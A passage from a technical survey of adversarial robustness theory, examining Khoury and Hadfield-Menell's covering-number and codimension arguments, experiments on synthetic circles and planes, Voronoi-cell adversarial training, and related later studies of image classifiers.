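| 10 | 636 | 135 | 41 | 32 |
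| 20 | 404,000 | 18,000 | 1,700 | 1,024 |

The advantage is largest against weak attacks, where it approaches 2ᵏ. Even so, with k = 20, s = 20 and ε = 0.5, the volume bound requires at least 4 × 10²⁴ points per plate for the nearest-neighbour cover and 7 × 10²⁸ for the ball cover, both far more than any data set contains.

The two limits on δ are also necessary in different senses. If δ exceeds √(1 − ε²), the balls leave part of the tube uncovered, however the training points are arranged. If δ exceeds 2√(1 − ε), the nearest-neighbour classifier fails only for some arrangements, such as one with a class B training point directly above the worst-covered point of class A. When the training points of the two plates sit opposite each other, the nearest-neighbour boundary is the flat surface at height 1 whatever δ is, so a single pair of opposite points is enough. The ratio in the table compares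 the covers that guarantee success for every arrangement, not the smallest training sets that can succeed.

### When the covering constants cancel

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell obtain the ratio by writing each covering number as a constant times V/δᵏ and cancelling the constants. This is correct for very large plates. As s grows, N(δ) approaches V/(ωₖδᵏ) times the covering density, which is the average number of balls over a point in the most efficient cover of k-dimensional space. The density depends on k but not on δ, so it cancels in the ratio and its exact value does not matter. Mathematicians know that value only roughly in high dimensions. *Covering large-dimensional Euclidean spaces by random translates of a given convex body* (2025) gives the best lower and upper bounds for large k as about 0.22k and 0.5k ln k.

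The constants do not cancel for small plates. If k = 20, ε = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the corners of each plate are 0.45 from its centre, so an attacker can get at most 0.95 from the centre. A ball of radius 1 around a training point at the centre then contains the whole tube around the plate. The ball-based learner and the nearest-neighbour classifier therefore each need one point per plate, and the ratio is 1. The 2018 version of the theorem states that the ratio is at least 2^(k/2), which here would be 1,024, without any condition on the size of the plates. In the 2019 version, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell claim only that the ratio grows at least in proportion to 2^(k/2). This allows for a constant factor, but the proof still cancels the constants without justification.

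The two simple volume bounds do not determine how large the plates have to be, because they differ by a factor of at least 2ᵏ, which is as large as the gap itself. A sharper upper bound by Rogers and Zong, which Naszódi includes in the survey, replaces 2ᵏ with a factor that Rogers had shown to be at most k ln k + k ln ln k + 5k. It also replaces V with the volume of the plate enlarged by δ on every side. For k = 20, s = 20 and ε = 0.5, the first factor is 182 and the enlargement multiplies the volume by 9.3. Together they reduce the provable ratio of covering numbers from 18,000 to about 11. The true ratio is probably in the thousands, because both covers are similarly inefficient, but these bounds do not prove it. For larger k, the exponential term easily dominates.

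The published proof also does not account for the edges of the plates. An attacker there can move outward within the plane of the plate, directly away from the nearest training point. The distance to that point is then ε + δ, so the ball-based learner needs δ ≤ 1 − ε. At ε = 0.5, this lowers its limit on δ from 0.87 to 0.5. At the same ε, an attacker who moves diagonally, outward and up, can defeat the nearest-neighbour classifier when δ is between 1.28 and 1.41, values that the stated condition allows. Extra training points near the edges fix both failures. On very large plates, these points are a negligible share of the total, so the limiting ratio does not change.

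### Nearest neighbour is a ball-based learner

The theorem has a more serious limitation when applied to adversarial training. The definition of a ball-based learner requires only that the learner give the right label within distance ρ of every training point. The nearest-neighbour classifier meets this requirement, because at a training point it withstands every attack smaller than ρ. A tie is possible only at a distance of exactly ρ.

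The nearest-neighbour classifier is itself a ball-based learner, so not every ball-based learner needs exponentially more data than it does. The theorem is about the worst learner that fits the definition. It shows that correctness in the balls is too weak a guarantee, but it does not show that a particular model trained on balls needs a dense training set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell nevertheless concluded in 2019 that using balls gives worse results both in theory and in practice. The claim about practice has to rest on experiments, including their own with small networks on planes.

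The plates show how much depends on the labels between the balls. One bad learner assigns each input the score

f(q) = 1 − (distance from q to the nearest class A training point)/ρ,

and labels it A if the score is positive and B otherwise. This is right inside all the balls, apart from ties on their surfaces. But it labels every gap between the class A balls as B, so it needs the full ball cover of plate A. The score has no sudden jumps, as it changes by at most 1/ρ per unit of distance. Limiting how fast a network's output can change therefore does not solve the problem by itself. If the score is 1 at a training point, such a limit guarantees its sign only within ρ of that point, which is the ball again.

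Now suppose a learner can use only flat boundaries and finds one that classifies every ball correctly. Suppose also that, ignoring height, some position c along the plates is a weighted average of the positions of the class A training points and also of those of the class B training points. Every class A training point is at least 1 from the boundary, because its whole ball lies on one side. Their weighted average, the point of plate A at position c, is therefore also at least 1 from the boundary. So is the point of plate B at position c, on the other side. These two points are only 2 apart, so the boundary must cross the line between them halfway and at right angles. The boundary is therefore the flat surface at height 1, which withstands every attack with ε < 1 everywhere on both plates.

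Such a position c exists whenever no flat boundary can separate the two classes by position alone. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover gives the probability that random examples cannot be separated this way. With k = 20, and each example equally likely to come from either plate, the probability is 50% for 42 examples and more than 99.99% for 84. The size of the plates does not matter. The flat learner trains on the same balls as the bad learner, which needs at least 7 × 10²⁸ points on plate A when s = 20.

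Flat boundaries suit parallel plates unusually well, but they would fail completely on the two concentric circles. Neural networks can represent both good and bad boundaries, so the amount of data they need depends on which boundaries training tends to find among the many that fit the balls. That can't be inferred from either density condition. A proof that adversarial training of networks is inefficient would have to show that training favours boundaries that misclassify points between the balls, and a proof that it is efficient would have to rule those boundaries out.

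## Why balls around training points miss most of the space near the data

A classifier that labels every point inside the balls correctly can still mislabel points between them, so the share of the tube that the balls fill matters. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for balls of radius ε around a fixed number of training points, this share of the tube of radius ε approaches zero as the codimension d − k grows.

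### The volume bound

The argument uses ℓ2 distance and compares two volumes. As before, V is the volume of the data manifold, and ω(j) is that of a j-dimensional ball of radius 1. The n balls have a total volume of at most n·ω(d)·εᵈ, which they reach only if no two overlap. At each point of the manifold, the tube contains a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε in the perpendicular directions. For a flat manifold these perpendicular balls never meet, so the tube has a volume of at least ω(d − k)·ε^(d−k)·V. The share of the tube inside the balls is therefore at most

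( ω(d) / ω(d − k) ) · nεᵏ / V.

To see how the first factor behaves, slice a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 at right angles to the manifold. At distance t from the centre, the slice is a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius √(1 − t²). Its volume is (1 − t²)^((d−k)/2) times that of the central slice, which is at most e^(−(d−k)t²/2). This is a bell curve of width 1/√(d − k). Adding up the slices over the k directions along the manifold gives at most (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), and so

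share of the tube inside the balls ≤ (2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · nεᵏ / V.

With n fixed, the right-hand side goes to zero as the codimension grows, because each ball covers less of the tube's slices away from its training point. Halfway from the training point to the edge of the ball, the ball contains 87% of the tube's slice in codimension 1, 24% in codimension 10 and less than a millionth in codimension 100.

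For curved manifolds, ε must also be smaller than the length R in the bound of Niyogi and colleagues, so that the perpendicular balls do not meet. Even then, by Hermann Weyl's formula for the volume of tubes, the tube around a saddle-shaped surface in three dimensions can have up to a third less volume than the published proof assumes. For surfaces, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so it does not affect the limit.

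### A plane sampled on a grid

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out the case of a flat manifold sampled on their grid of spacing 2δ/√k, with δ as the radius of both the balls and the tube. For a plane, k = 2, each training point accounts for an area of 2δ², and ω(d)/ω(d − 2) is exactly 2π/d. The balls thus fill at most

(2π/d) · δ²/(2δ²) = π/d

of the tube. The cover radius cancels, so a finer grid does not help if the balls shrink with it. At d = 12 the balls fill at most 26% of the tube, and at d = 502 at most 0.6%. In both cases every point of the plane itself is inside a ball, so a learner that is right in the balls makes no mistakes on unaltered data.

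The same comparison gives a lower bound on the number of balls of radius ε that can fill the whole tube:

n ≥ ((d − k)/(2π))^(k/2) · V/εᵏ.

This grows as a power of d, with an exponent that depends on k. The table gives the sharper value for a plane of side 20 with ε = 1. Covering the plane alone takes about 200 grid points, whatever the value of d.

| Input dimension d | Share of the tube inside the grid's balls, at most | Balls needed to fill the tube, at least |
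|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 255 |
| 12 | 26% | 764 |
| 102 | 3.1% | 6,500 |
| 502 | 0.6% | 32,000 |

The lower bound allows the balls to be centred anywhere. If the centres must lie on the data manifold, as training points do, no finite number of balls is enough. Suppose y is a point of the plane that is not a training point, and z is the point reached by moving ε from y at right angles to the plane. The distance from z to a training point x is √(ε² + ‖y − x‖²), which is more than ε for every x.

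Suppose that the data are images with d = 3,072 and k = 20, and that the training set has V/(ωₖεᵏ) points, the fewest that could form an ε-cover. Its balls would fill at most 5 × 10⁻²⁶ of the tube.

### Why the density conditions do not depend on codimension

The density condition for the ball-based learner, δ ≤ ρ − ε, guarantees that the balls contain the whole tube, and it does not involve d. This is consistent with the volume bound, which applies when the balls and the tube have the same radius. The ball-based learner's balls have radius ρ, which is larger than the tube's radius, ε.

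On a flat manifold, a ball of radius r around a training point x contains the tube's entire slice over every y within √(r² − ε²) of x, in any codimension. This follows from Pythagoras, as with the two plates. When r = ε, that distance is zero, so the ball contains a full slice only at x, and elsewhere the share it contains depends on the codimension. Similarly, the general density condition for balls of radius r becomes δ ≤ r − ε, so r = ε allows no gap between training points.

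The fraction of the tube that the balls cover also depends on the norm. For a line parallel to one of the coordinate axes, the ℓ∞ tube is a long box, and cubes of half-width ε around training points 2ε apart fill all of it except the ends, in any dimension d. For a line along the main diagonal, cubes with the same ℓ∞ spacing touch only at their corners and fill 1/d of the tube. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the usual kind on images, the volume missed therefore depends on how the data manifold lies relative to the axes.

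### Training with a larger radius than the attack

Slightly larger balls help a great deal in this geometry, which is a reason to train with a radius r above the attack radius ε. On a flat manifold, a ball covers every attack that starts within √(r² − ε²) of its training point. This distance is 0.46ε for r = 1.1ε, 0.66ε for r = 1.2ε and 1.73ε for r = 2ε. On a very large flat manifold with k = 20, raising r from 1.1ε to 1.2ε cuts the number of training points needed by a factor of about 1,600.

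The radius is limited to ρ because larger balls around training points of different classes can overlap. A particular training set may allow a larger radius, up to half the smallest distance between its differently labelled points.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) notes that the attack radii in common use are often much smaller than the distance between classes, which puts them below the limit. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) sets a stricter limit, requiring the training radius to be below a third of the training set's separation distance. It links larger radii to label noise and to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data falls behind robustness on the training set.

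In practice, a larger training radius has brought modest gains. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained with radii 1.1 and 1.2 times the test radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reported a marginal improvement in robustness. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) found that, within a certain range, a larger training radius improved robustness on CIFAR-10 at several attack radii. For handwritten digits, *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) used a training radius of 0.2 for attacks of radius 0.1, and 0.4 for attacks of radius 0.3, to reduce overfitting.

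These gains are far smaller than one might expect from a factor of 1,600, which applies only when the training set is dense enough for the balls to reach the data between training points. Image sets are probably nowhere near that dense. Using the same radius for every image also causes problems. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) found that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, whose balls include nearby images of another class, and needlessly small for others. It therefore chose a separate radius for each training image, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

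### What a share of volume leaves out

Balls around training points can miss almost all of the tube and still stop attacks only slightly weaker than ε, because in high codimension nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its surface. With d − k = 500, less than 1% of the volume lies within 0.99ε of a plane. For example, if a grid of training points is a 0.43ε-cover of a plane in 502 dimensions, every point within 0.9ε of the plane is inside a ball of radius ε, although the balls fill at most 3.4% of the tube.

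Covering a large share of this space would not guarantee robustness either, because an attacker looks for the worst point, not a random one. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) tested an ordinarily trained network under ℓ2 attacks. As the attack radius grew, accuracy under attack soon dropped to zero, while the share of perturbations that fooled the network rose much more slowly. Over a wide range of radii, the network therefore failed on every attacked image even though many of the allowed perturbations were harmless.

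A network can still classify points correctly where there are no balls. The flat learner on the two plates was right everywhere between them. On CIFAR-10, the network that Yan and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks withstood attacks of size 0.5 on 70.1% of test images. Its 50,000 training images are almost certainly too few for balls of that radius to reach most test images, let alone the tube around them. The volume bound therefore rules out coverage alone as the explanation for this robustness.

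### Networks trained on low-dimensional data

Later work has answered, for simple networks, whether training leaves the boundary wrong just off the data manifold. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The data lie on a flat k-dimensional subspace, and ordinary training adjusts only the weights of the hidden units.

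Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, all of which lie in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the output for the data, but it affects the output when an attacker moves an input off the subspace.

Melamed and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the output's slope in the perpendicular directions is at least

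√( α(d − k)/(2d) ),

where α is the share of hidden units that are active at the input. With half the units active and d much larger than k, this is about 0.5. If each coordinate has a size of about 1, an input with 3,072 coordinates has a length of about 55. The network's output at its least confident training points grows only as a power of log d, so a comparatively short move can be enough to change the label.

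A steep slope does not prove that such a move exists, since the slope may change along the way. A second theorem proves that one does, and that the same direction works for every input on the subspace, with only the length varying. But the theorem requires d − k ≥ 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which at d = 3,072 allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique.

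Smaller starting weights reduce the slope off the subspace, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, then attacked 200 points. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, attacks off the subspace had to be larger to succeed, but there was almost no effect on attacks within it.

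The codimension was the same throughout, so robustness also depends on the training method. This helps explain how adversarial training can work with so little coverage. Its altered examples have components off the subspace, so they change the leftover weights even when the balls fill almost none of the tube.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, objected that leftover weights matter only because training stops early. If training continued indefinitely, the trained weights would grow without limit, making the leftover ones negligible. In their own model, the data form clusters, each with its own random offset in the full input space, including the extra directions. The network learns to use these offsets to predict the label, so an attacker can imitate the offset of another class.

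For two-layer networks trained to convergence, they proved an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful attack in the extra directions. As the number of extra dimensions, d − k, grows, the bound falls and then levels off in ℓ2 distance, but goes to zero in ℓ∞ distance. Much of this difference only reflects how the two norms measure size. In simulations with 1,000 data points of intrinsic dimension 100, unrestricted attacks pointed increasingly off the manifold as the input dimension grew. Regularisation and smaller starting weights helped only slightly, which is some evidence for their account over that of Melamed and colleagues.

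They also tested real images by adding a grey border to handwritten digits. The border preserves all distances between images and adds no information about the digit. Yet the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool an ordinarily trained network shrank as the border grew, then levelled off. A classifier that ignored the border would have been no easier to fool, so the extra vulnerability came from the network.

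In a second test, Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The number of input values per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while estimates of the data's intrinsic dimension barely changed (from 29 to 31 by one method). All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on unaltered images, but those trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

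*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found the same trend across several data sets, network designs and defences. On one data set, increasing the image size from 64 to 400 pixels reduced the mean squared change needed to cause a wrong label from 0.00067 to 0.000043, so the typical change per pixel fell to about a quarter of its earlier size. The study leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

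Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They attribute adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other. In small models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a larger image network, they could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly.

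### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold for each class, meaning the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from an image of random noise and following the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, until the confidence passed 90%.

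They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The variance-based estimate of dimension equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and 3,072 if CIFAR-10-sized images vary equally in every direction. The nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-closest neighbour by its distance to its closest. For data of dimension m, the share of samples with a ratio above μ is μ⁻ᵐ, so m can be estimated from the observed ratios. With too few samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, and its values for networks are lower bounds.

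| CIFAR-10 inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs a standard network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Across 18 networks, most of them from RobustBench's list, the estimated dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none had been trained to reduce it. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and the samples looked like noise. For one with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and samples from these classes were recognisable as the animals.

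The pattern also holds for larger images and for networks that aren't trained on fixed labels. On photographs with 150,528 input values, the participation ratio was above 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for natural images of one class. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it was above 135,000 both for descriptions of real scenes and for a string of meaningless letters.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that these high dimensions cause adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so any image is near the set of inputs that the network assigns to some other class. They illustrate this with an m-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

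(D − m)/6 + max( 0, √(m/6) − R′ )²,

where R′ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction missing from the ellipsoid adds 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random pixel values. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small m to about 50 for an ellipsoid of full dimension.

This illustration involves larger distances than real attacks do. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change that the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 allows. The networks do show the predicted trend. Searches that started from random noise covered a squared distance near zero for the sets of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. Searches that started from natural images covered similar, slightly smaller distances.

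Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the participation ratio partly measures how easily a network can be fooled, which is what it is meant to explain. If a network is easy to push to 90% confidence, the search stops early and the samples stay close to the random noise it started from, so the ratio is high. The standard network's ratio is about 3,060, while a million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because of sampling error. The network's samples therefore still vary almost exactly like the starting noise.

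Strictly, the set of inputs that a network classifies with more than 90% confidence has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network. Confidence varies continuously with the input, so each of these inputs is surrounded by a small ball of others that also exceed 90%. The dimension estimates therefore describe how evenly the samples spread. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, because their confidence on images they classify correctly is typically 60–70%, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. The recognisable animals are harder to dismiss, because they show that the search had to build some structure of the class before the robust networks became confident.

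Codimension also cannot explain why robust accuracy ranges from 0% to over 70% across the 18 networks, because they all classify the same kind of images, with the same codimension. Salvatore and colleagues further object to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account because other researchers have found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, where codimension plays no part.

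## Tests on synthetic circles and planes, and training on Voronoi cells

To test the theory, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built two data sets whose reach and codimension they could set exactly. Circles is the pair of concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points and 1,000 random test points on each. Planes consists of two parallel squares of side 20, one 2 units directly above the other. Both data sets have a reach of 1. Adding coordinates that are zero for every data point raises the codimension without changing the distances between points.

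All the networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and were trained for 250 passes through the data. Results are averages over 20 retrainings from different random starts. The networks were tested against two ℓ2 attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes 30 steps of length 0.05, recomputing the direction each time.

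The networks were large enough to represent a robust boundary. On Circles in the plane, a boundary made of straight pieces that withstands attacks of size up to ε must stay between radius 1 + ε and 3 − ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula shows that it needs at least π / arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)) pieces, which means 8 pieces for ε = 0.9. A network with 100 hidden units can easily represent that many. The same boundary works in any codimension if the network ignores the extra coordinates. On Planes, a single flat boundary is enough.

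### Circles: robustness falls as codimension rises

The networks were trained on the Circles dataset in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. Their robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose, under both attacks and whether they were trained with Adam or stochastic gradient descent. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled nearly all of the same attacked points correctly in every codimension.

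Those attacks targeted the networks, so they do not show how nearest neighbour would fare against attacks designed for it, but the density condition does. With 1,000 random points on the outer circle, the largest gap between neighbours is typically about 0.14, so the cover radius is about 0.07. The nearest-neighbour classifier then withstands every attack of size up to about 0.96, whatever the codimension. The training set was therefore dense enough for robust classification, and the networks' weakness came from how they classified points off the plane.

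This happens because the first-layer weights on the extra coordinates keep their random starting values, an effect that Melamed and colleagues later analysed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also drew slices of the learned boundaries in three dimensions, at heights from −5 to 5. The boundaries above and below the training data varied with the optimiser and the length of training.

They then measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. Most perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular, and they took this as evidence that codimension plays a role. But a circle has only one tangent direction at each point, so in high dimensions a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the circle. The last column of the table gives the share of random directions that would fall within the same 10°.

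| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In codimension 10, the perturbations were far more perpendicular than random ones. In codimension 500 they were slightly less perpendicular than random ones, so the 93% is not evidence that attacks favour perpendicular directions. The 88% in codimension 1 has a simpler explanation, which is that the perpendicular direction there is radial and leads straight to the other circle.

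### Planes: adversarial training against nearest neighbour

On Planes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, adapted to ℓ2 distance, with a training radius of 1. The training points formed a regular grid, and the test points were the centres of the grid's squares, the points on the planes farthest from the training points. They used training sets of 450, 1,682 and 6,498 points, which form a 1-cover, a 0.5-cover and a 0.25-cover respectively.

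With 450 points, BIM still found adversarial examples for ε below 1, and at smaller ε as the codimension rose. Denser training sets helped mainly in low codimension, and even 6,498 points brought only a small improvement in high codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points labelled every attacked point correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that it is much more sample-efficient than adversarial training, as their theorem predicts.

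The comparison favours nearest neighbour, because the two planes seem to have had identical grids. The three training sets contain 2 × 15², 2 × 29² and 2 × 57² points, as they would if each plane had the same grid. If so, every training point has another directly opposite it on the other plane. A single such pair would be enough for a perfect score, so the method's perfect score is little evidence of how many points it needs.

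A fairer test would shift one grid by half a square, so that its training points sit directly opposite the other plane's test points. The nearest-neighbour classifier would then withstand attacks of size up to 1 − δ²/4, by the formula for parallel plates. A learner that is correct throughout all the balls of radius 1 would withstand attacks of size up to √(1 − δ²) at the test points. The table compares these limits.

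| Training points | Cover radius δ | Correct in all balls, ε up to | Nearest neighbour, identical grids | Nearest neighbour, shifted grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 6,498 | 0.25 | 0.968 | 1 | 0.98 |

The density theory therefore predicts a large advantage for nearest neighbour with 450 points and almost none with 6,498.

### Where the networks departed from the theory

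The trained networks did better than this prediction in some cases and worse in others. With 450 points, a worst-case ball-based learner could fail at every test point for every ε above zero, because the balls only just reach those points. The networks did far better. In the 2019 version of the experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell summarised robustness by the normalised area under the accuracy curve, which is the average accuracy over all attack radii from zero to the largest tested. Adversarial training on 450 points scored 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500. Most of the networks' correct answers under attack were at points where the balls provide no guarantee.

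With denser training sets, the networks did worse than they would have if they had classified every point in the balls correctly. The limits in the table hold in any codimension, so any error that an attack found below 0.866 with the 0.5-cover, or below 0.968 with the 0.25-cover, was inside a ball where the network had been adversarially trained to give the right label.

These errors are failures of optimisation, since the training points were dense enough and a flat boundary would have classified every ball correctly. More data may not remove them. The experiment is therefore weaker support for the theorem, which assumes a learner that makes no errors inside the balls.

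Khoury and Hadfield-Menell themselves found a possible problem with projected gradient descent, the attack used in training. They trained a network on a two-dimensional version of Planes and plotted the gradient of its loss. The gradient was close to zero everywhere except near the decision axis, and just off the data it curved sideways. Projected gradient descent therefore wasted part of its allowed perturbation moving along the data, while FGSM and BIM, which ignore the gradient's size, moved straight to the axis. As a result, the network was more robust to the attack it had trained against than to these simpler ones.

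They concluded that the defence of Mądry and colleagues hides its gradients from attackers. The evidence supports this for their own ℓ2 version, but the original ℓ∞ search uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so small gradients do not slow it in the same way.

The training radius may have added to the difficulty. It was equal to the reach, so if the grids were identical, the balls around each pair of opposite points touched at the midpoint. If a network assigns probability p to class A there, the worst loss in the class A ball is at least −ln p, and the worst loss in the class B ball is at least −ln(1 − p). The average of the two is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, for every network. A network that ignores its input and always outputs 50% achieves this value, so if the search had always found the worst point, no network could have had a lower training loss.

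A slightly smaller radius removes the conflict with little loss of robustness. A classifier that is correct in the balls of radius 0.9 around the 0.25-cover is still guaranteed to be robust up to radius 0.86 at the test points.

### Replacing the balls with Voronoi cells

In 2019, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proposed keeping adversarial training but changing the region that it searches. Instead of a ball around the training point x, the search covers the point's Voronoi cell, Vor(x):

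minimise  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x̂ in Vor(x) of L(θ, x̂, y) ].

The cells fill the whole space, so together they contain the entire tube in any codimension. On Planes, each cell away from the edges is a small square along the plane but extends infinitely into the extra dimensions.

The cells also adapt to the local distance between classes. If the nearest training point of another class is at distance D from x, the wall between their cells crosses the line joining the two points at D/2. The search therefore has more room where classes are farther apart, and nobody has to choose ε. Cells of different classes meet only at their walls, so they can't overlap as balls do when the radius is too large.

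*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) tests classifiers against an attacker who must stay inside both the ball and the Voronoi cell around a training point. It proves that the ball lies inside the cell if its radius is less than half the distance to the nearest other training point, so for such radii the new attacker is no weaker than the usual one.

A network that solved the Voronoi objective perfectly would reproduce the nearest-neighbour classifier, so the method in effect trains a network to imitate that classifier near the data. It should therefore work best where distance between inputs is a good guide to their class, as on Planes, and it inherits that classifier's errors elsewhere.

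The search must satisfy the constraint ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − z‖ for every other training point z, which gives 49,999 constraints for CIFAR-10. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only the m = 10 training points nearest to x in each other class, which leaves 90 constraints for a data set with ten classes. They dropped all constraints from x's own class because a perturbed point that moves closer to another example of that class still has the correct label. Because the neighbours are chosen by their distance from x, a search that moves far from x may enter another class's cell without violating any of the 90 constraints.

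For ℓ2 distance, squaring both sides of a constraint cancels the term ‖x̂‖² and leaves

2(z − x) · x̂ ≤ ‖z‖² − ‖x‖².

This is a linear condition on x̂, so the cell is convex, and standard methods can project a point back onto it after each step. In other norms the cell need not be convex, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used a simpler rule. The search starts at x, follows the gradient, and stops before the first step that would violate a constraint. This is fast, but the search can't move along the cell's boundary to look for a point with higher loss. The number and length of the steps also limit how far the search can go, so together they act something like a radius.

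### Results and how far to trust them

On Planes with 450 training points, Voronoi training raised the area under the accuracy curve from 0.94 to 0.99 in codimension 10, and from 0.87 to 0.92 in codimension 500. A network that classified every point in the cells correctly would have had perfect accuracy for every ε below 1, so the remaining shortfall in codimension 500 is hard to attribute to a lack of training points. Training on Voronoi cells solved the coverage problem but still did not find a fully correct boundary.

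The most striking result was on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The Voronoi-trained network and the network of Mądry and colleagues were almost equally robust up to an ℓ∞ attack radius of ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network was 76.3% accurate and the other network 2.6%. The area under the curve was 0.81 for the Voronoi-trained network and 0.67 for the other.

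Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for attacks of 0.3, so its collapse at 0.4 was expected. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore trained another network on balls of radius 0.4. After 150 passes through the data its area was 0.76, so the larger radius alone closed about two thirds of the gap between 0.67 and 0.81. But the new network was less robust than both others for ε below 0.3. The training also took some tuning, since stopping after 100 passes gave a much weaker network in that range.

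On CIFAR-10, both methods had an area of 0.29, so by this measure the advantage of Voronoi training on Planes and MNIST did not extend to photographs. The Voronoi-trained network was less accurate on unaltered images but more robust to large attacks.

These figures come only from FGSM and BIM. Both attacks follow gradients, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already shown how training can make gradients misleading. The 2019 tests did not include the gradient-free attack they had proposed in 2018, which moves an image towards each of the other test images in turn, as far as ε allows, and checks whether the label changes.

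Later work shows how much this can matter. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and applied it to 49 defended networks. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, was the strongest or joint strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. One network kept 99.1% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under a gradient attack but only 90.9% under Square Attack.

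The main results do not include a Voronoi-trained network, so the 76.3% has not had the kind of test that lowered many other figures. It deserves particular caution because ε = 0.4 is close to the absolute limit for MNIST of 0.5, at which an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The comparison did include the network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%, so hidden gradients were evidently not a large part of its robustness.

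### A separate radius for each example

Other methods keep the ball but give each training example its own radius. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets the radius to the example's margin, its distance from the network's current decision boundary. It estimates the margin by running an ordinary attack to get a direction, then searching along that direction for the point where the predicted label changes. Training at that point pushes the boundary away from the example, and this continues until the margin reaches a chosen maximum. If the network already misclassifies an example, the method trains on it unaltered.

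According to their analysis, a fixed radius can fail when it is larger than an example's margin, because lowering the worst loss in the ball may not move the boundary away from the example and may even bring it closer. They followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images during ℓ2 training. With a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images ended with a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under their method. Fixed-radius training had enlarged the margins of easy images but largely failed to do so for hard ones.

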